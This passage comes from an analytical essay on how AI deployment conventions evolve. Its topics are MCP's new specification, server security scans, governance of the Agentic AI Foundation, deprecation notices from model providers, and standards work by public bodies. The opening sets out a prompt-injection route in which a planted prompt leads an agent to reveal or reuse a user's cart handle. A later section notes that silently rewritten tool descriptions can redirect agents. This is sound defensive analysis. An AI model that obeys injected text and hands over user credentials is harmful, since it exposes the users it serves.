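Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the new version moves enforcement out of the protocol and onto developers and the devices where agents run. The main example is a handle, such as a cart ID, which is part of the text the model reads. The old session ID travelled in a header that the model never saw. An attacker could use prompt injection to get an agent to reveal a user's handle or to use one the attacker had planted. If the server treats the handle as proof of identity, the attacker controls the cart.

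Kearns, writing for the foundation that hosts MCP, gives developers much the same warning. A handle identifies a cart but doesn't show that the caller is allowed to use it, so the server has to check ownership on every call. Developers also have to decide when a handle expires, because there is no session whose end would trigger its cleanup.

Kale is right about who now has to do this work, but it is less clear that the old design was safer. The session didn't necessarily establish who was calling, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes, and a server that accepted any valid session ID as proof of identity had the same flaw. A stolen handle is useless to an attacker if the server checks who owns it, so the new design mainly makes a missing check easier to exploit.

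Many developers leave out basic checks. In August 2026, Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 MCP servers for common weaknesses (*Same Name, Different Server*). The scan flagged 9.57 percent for accepting network connections without authentication. Kraishan inspected a sample of these warnings by hand and judged 71 percent correct, which lowers the estimate to about 7 percent, or roughly a thousand servers. The scan looked for risky patterns in code, so it doesn't show that anyone could exploit all of them.

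### Tool descriptions can change without notice

MCP's deprecation policy protects developers from sudden changes to the protocol, but not from changes to the tools. As Lane points out, a server's owner can change how every connected agent behaves by rewriting a tool's description, because the description works as an instruction to the model. The registry lets owners mark a whole server as deprecated, but not an individual tool, and it has no field for the date when a server will stop working.

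Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry. About 41 percent had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's address had moved to a different host under the same name. MCP doesn't notify clients that have already installed the server of such a change. Most of the owners had probably just changed hosting companies, but a user who approved a server in June could be sending data to a stranger's computer in September, and the client couldn't detect the change.

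Client developers could fix much of this without a new protocol version. Kraishan recommends pinning, in which a client records what the user approved. The client could then ask for approval again if a tool's description or address changed.

### Whether stability will slow later safety changes

The six-month cycle is close to MCP's past pace. The protocol's first five versions appeared between November 2024 and July 2026, about five months apart on average, with an eight-month gap before the last one. But a safety proposal finished in August 2027, after the September release had closed to new features, would have to wait until late March 2028.

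Removing a dangerous feature would normally take twelve to eighteen months. According to Zuplo, the policy lets maintainers shorten the wait to ninety days in a security emergency. They haven't yet removed any feature under the policy, so nobody knows how readily they would use the exception.

Optional protections can be added at any time as extensions, which are released on their own schedules. A standard label showing where data came from could start this way. However, if only one side supports an extension, that side must either carry on without it or refuse the request. Most developers will probably carry on, because refusing loses the connection, but they will then lack the protection when dealing with the least careful servers.

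Migration will take longer than any of these deadlines. The new authorization rules don't apply to a connection until both programs adopt them, and most servers haven't. The July release gave server owners a reason to upgrade by making their servers simpler and cheaper to run. It combined that benefit with the security rules, much as TLS 1.3 combined security improvements with faster connections. Server owners would have less reason to adopt a later version that only added restrictions. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security among the next priorities, alongside better tools for developers, so a later release could again combine security rules with practical benefits.

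The promise of stability could also speed up safety changes. The maintainers expect that developers who have written programs for the July version will be able to adopt later versions without rewriting their connection code. If so, upgrading will take much less work than it did in 2026, and a new safety rule should spread faster than the present ones have. The release of 30 March 2027 will be the first test of this, and repeating Wang and colleagues' survey a few months later would show whether servers had been upgraded any faster.

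## Who can still change these conventions

MCP's maintainers could rewrite the protocol because developers already accepted their authority over it. Authority over the other conventions is scattered. Each company controls its own API, a foundation maintains several shared formats, and public bodies have mostly issued only drafts and advice so far. Nobody controls the practice of assigning roles to messages or of pricing by the token.

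### How much warning companies give

A company can change its own service faster than anyone can change a shared format. The main limit is the notice it has promised customers. The minimum notice periods below come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, AWS's *Model lifecycle* and a 2025 policy from Microsoft.

| Provider | Usual minimum notice before a model closes | Shorter periods |
|---|---|---|
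| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for specialized models, and as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None listed for publicly released models |
| Amazon Bedrock, for models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months for most models | 45 days for the rest |
| Microsoft's cloud (2025) | 60 days | 30 days before a preview model is upgraded |

The same model can be shut down on different dates on different platforms. On Bedrock, customers may also lose access early if they don't use a model for 15 days during the notice period, which could surprise a company that uses it only for a monthly report.

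OpenAI's promise of at least six months' notice has an exception for safety and compliance. On 14 October 2026, the company announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027. Neither is a preview or an obviously specialized model, so the six-month minimum seems to apply. A developer on OpenAI's forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

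These periods apply to models, but OpenAI has recently given about as much notice for interfaces, with 180 days for stored prompts and six months for an audio translation endpoint. Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* lists a year for a module in one of its software kits. Some restrictions start immediately, though. When OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 about limits on self-serve fine-tuning, organizations that had never used it could no longer start.

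Anthropic removed the temperature setting in stages, which shows how a company can drop an old convention without breaking every program at once. Its newer models first began to reject any value other than the default. Then, in the API version dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed the setting and two related ones for all models. Programs that request an earlier version can still set the temperature on models older than Claude 4.7 until those models are retired. OpenAI had removed the same setting from GPT-6 Astra in September. Within a year, two competitors have dropped one of the most familiar settings in the request format, apparently without needing to agree on it.

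### The foundation that holds the shared formats

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. The new foundation started with MCP from Anthropic, AGENTS.md from OpenAI, and goose, an agent framework from the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). By August 2026, it also hosted a gateway for agent traffic and A2A, a protocol that Google launched for agents to delegate work to each other (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Open Responses joined in October.

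Companies pay to join. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* gives these terms:

| Level | Annual fee | What the member gets |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (8 places, all taken) | $350,000 | A seat on the governing board and full voting rights |
| Gold | $200,000 | A say in electing a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on size | Working groups and committee nominations |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities, governments) | Free | Participation, but no vote or board seat |

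Companies that don't already belong to the Linux Foundation pay more. The Agentic AI Foundation's Platinum members are Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation had 190 members in total by May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026).

The fees drew criticism the day after the launch. Melvin Carvalho called the arrangement "a pay for access model" on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that W3C charges fees too, mostly to pay its staff.

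The fees give companies influence over the foundation, but not over the text of MCP. The board decides on the budget and approves new projects. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) explains that the board has also appointed a Technical Committee, with one person from each Platinum member, to review proposed projects. An Anthropic employee chairs the committee and a Microsoft employee is co-chair, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. But each project controls its own technical decisions, so a company could pay $350,000 a year and still have no vote on a change to the protocol.

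Control of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is much more concentrated. Under its published rules, two lead maintainers have the final say. They can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers, who meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. Only the leads can propose a change to these rules, and it needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers (currently six of eight, counting the leads) and from a Linux Foundation company.

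Both lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Delimarsky became a lead in April 2026, when Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer, became a core maintainer (Model Context Protocol (2026)). Nick Cooper, an OpenAI employee, is also a core maintainer. Seats belong to individuals, so maintainers keep them if they change employers.

Two Anthropic employees can in practice block any change to the specification. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that "no single member can steer things unilaterally," which is formally true because Anthropic as a company has no vote. The two employees' power is limited because anyone may copy the specification and develop a rival version, though the Linux Foundation holds the trademark. And if OpenAI or Microsoft refused to support a new rule in its products, most users would never encounter it.

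Competitors can agree quickly when a change benefits all of them. In January 2026, MCP gained its first official extension, which lets tools return interactive pages such as dashboards and forms. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, partly from software OpenAI already had, and both ChatGPT and Claude adopted it. Agreeing on a safety restriction would be harder, because some competitors would have to give something up.

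The public has little formal representation. Government agencies can join the foundation for free but can't vote. They can take part in working groups on subjects such as security, identity and regulation, which send proposals to the board and the committee. Anyone can also propose a change to MCP, so a government researcher with a well-designed safety feature could get it considered. The foundation has no control over chat windows, refusal codes or prices.

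### What public bodies are working on

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has come closest to addressing the technical conventions. In February 2026, it launched a programme on AI agents that covers interoperability, identity and security, as SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports. Public comments were due in March and April, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

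Two NIST publications relate to tool calls and MCP. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, is the second post in a series on identity, authentication and authorization for agents, the same problems that MCP's new login rules address. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft list of terms for attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, which is open for public comment until 18 December 2026. NIST intends the draft to inform later standards, so its categories could outlast the systems they describe, although the draft doesn't set a message format.

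In 2025, the IETF started one working group to design a way for website owners to state whether AI companies may use their content, and another to design a way for automated visitors to prove who they are. Neither changes how developers instruct a model or call its tools. A W3C community group has come closer to tool calls by developing WebMCP, which would let a web page offer functions to an agent in the user's browser, each with a name, a description and a list of arguments. Community groups can publish specifications, but these aren't official W3C standards.

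European standards bodies are writing standards to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission requested them in 2023, and the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. A draft standard on quality management reached public consultation in October 2025. The following month, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 for many systems. The requested standards cover subjects such as logging and human oversight, so they could affect what a company records about an agent's tool calls and when a person must be able to step in, without prescribing a request format.

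The nearest deadline comes from the White House accord that six AI companies signed in September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The control standards are due by 31 January 2027.

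These standards concern how companies run themselves, but they could affect two of the conventions. An auditor might want a log of every change to a system prompt, or a count of refusals defined the same way at each company. If the standards required either, companies would have a reason to build it, which their customers have never given them. The formats will probably stay as they are if the standards require only a general process for managing risk.

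### Agents that can rewrite old code

In Paul David's account of the QWERTY keyboard, typists who wanted to switch layouts each had to retrain at their own expense. AI can now rewrite much of the software built on AI conventions, which makes it cheaper to leave an old format.

Some of the best measurements come from *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025), which describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. Their software searched Google's code for places that needed to change and had a language model write the edits, which people then reviewed. The developers submitted 595 changes containing 93,574 edits, 69 percent of them written by the model. They estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations.

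The estimate of time saved is weaker evidence than the count of edits, because programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20 percent faster when the work had actually taken 19 percent longer. Google also has unusually good conditions for this kind of work, since its code is in one place and much of it has tests.

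Agents that worked without such help did less well. *FreshBrew* (2025) had agents move 228 projects to a newer version of Java, choosing projects with thorough tests so that an agent couldn't easily break something unnoticed. The best model successfully moved 52.3 percent of them. Models have improved greatly since these studies, and moving a program from one AI request format to another is usually a smaller job than updating a Java project.

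Easier migration can also reduce the risk of moving first. In the earlier example, each of the two companies earned 10 with the old standard, 13 if both moved and 4 if it moved alone. With a 60 percent chance that the other would follow, moving first was worth an average of 9.4, less than the 10 from staying. If coding agents make it so easy to support both standards that a company moving alone still earns 8, moving first is worth 0.6 × 13 + 0.4 × 8, or 11, and both companies move.

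Switching models still takes work after an agent has rewritten the code, and the new model may not behave like the old one. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests on both models and compare the answers, speed and cost. Complaints on its forum are often about behaviour rather than code. One developer asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until there was "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement", and another feared that losing an image model would spoil the look of a game. A coding agent can't make a new image model draw like the old one by changing the model's name in the program.

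### Models that keep writing old code

A model learns to program mostly from code that people wrote before its training ended. When an interface changes, the training data may contain thousands of examples of the old way to call it and hardly any of the new way.

Wang, Huang and colleagues measured how often models use outdated library functions in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2025). They collected 145 cases in which eight popular Python libraries had replaced an old function with a new one, and had seven models complete 28,125 pieces of code where one of the two belonged. When the models used either function, they chose the old one roughly 25 to 38 percent of the time, depending on the model. They chose it much more often when the surrounding code was out of date.

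Telling a model which library version to use doesn't fully solve this. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tested models on 328 Python problems that each specified a library version, and checked the answers by running the code. Leading commercial models solved only about half.

Models also favour tools that are already popular. In *LLMs Love Python* (2025), Twist and colleagues asked eight models to start projects where the need for speed made Python a poor choice. The models used Python in 58 percent of cases and never used Rust, a faster language. They also often added NumPy, a widely used numerical library, to programs that didn't need it. A new request format could face the same disadvantage, since developers who let a model choose would tend to get the format with the most existing examples.

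If models write calls in an old format and developers publish the code, later models may train on it, which could entrench the format further. In Arthur's terms, each earlier adopter then adds to the old standard's value in two ways, by giving others someone to connect with and by teaching models to use it.

Current coding agents are less exposed than the models in these studies because they can look things up. For example, OpenAI offers Codex users a skill that gives the agent current OpenAI documentation. If a provider has closed an old interface, the outdated call returns an error, and the agent can read the message and fix the code.

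The problem is worse where the old way still works, because nothing prompts a coding agent to replace a Chat Completions request that returns a good answer. Nothing prompts it to add a missing safety check either. A program that runs every tool call without asking a person for approval will pass its tests, and a model trained on thousands of such programs may well write another. Coding agents therefore help most with leaving a convention that someone is actively shutting down, and least with adding optional protections.

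### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other technologies and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission of the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

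Collingridge thought prediction would usually fail, so he recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct. Applied to deployment conventions, his advice would favour dated API versions, which let a company withdraw a setting in stages, over unwritten habits.

AI conventions fit the dilemma imperfectly, because people knew about some of the dangers from the start. OpenAI acknowledged the risk of prompt injection when it announced function calling in June 2023. More knowledge at the time would not have removed that risk, which remains today. Developers lacked both a good technical solution and a reason to accept the inconvenience of partial ones.

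### Acting now or waiting

The best reason to act now is that few people would have to agree. A handful of companies serve most requests and make the most widely used agents, and MCP has only a small group of maintainers. Several of these companies are still designing the relevant parts of their systems. A field that records where a piece of text came from would be easy to add today, when models and agents change every few months anyway. In five years, hospitals and banks may depend on agents that nobody has updated since they were installed, which could delay such a change much as old servers delayed the adoption of newer versions of TLS.

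Public bodies may also settle on wording while the technology is still changing. NIST's comment period and the deadline for the White House control standards fall within the next two months. Companies and safety researchers who want these documents to refer to comparable refusal counts or logs of prompt changes can ask much more easily now than after auditors have built their procedures.

But many rules that could have been written in the last few years would already be out of date. A 2024 rule might have required testers to set the temperature to zero so that others could reproduce their results. Companies could no longer comply with that rule on several leading models. A rule based on MCP's original sessions would have obstructed the July rewrite. Early standards also favour the companies already involved in writing them, because the first draft tends to be based on those companies' existing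 products.

Another risk is choosing a protection that looks good but does little. For example, users who get too many requests for approval start approving everything. Once a law requires a particular dialogue box, companies have to keep showing it even if people have stopped reading it.

These arguments apply to different kinds of decision. Waiting makes sense for detailed categories, such as the reasons for a refusal, because the companies are still changing them. It makes less sense for room to add things later, such as an optional field that old programs can safely ignore, because this takes little work and commits nobody to a particular answer. Regulators can similarly require a result instead of a format. A rule that an auditor must be able to find out who approved the deletion of a customer's records would still apply after another rewrite of MCP, but a rule that named the message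 carrying the approval might not.
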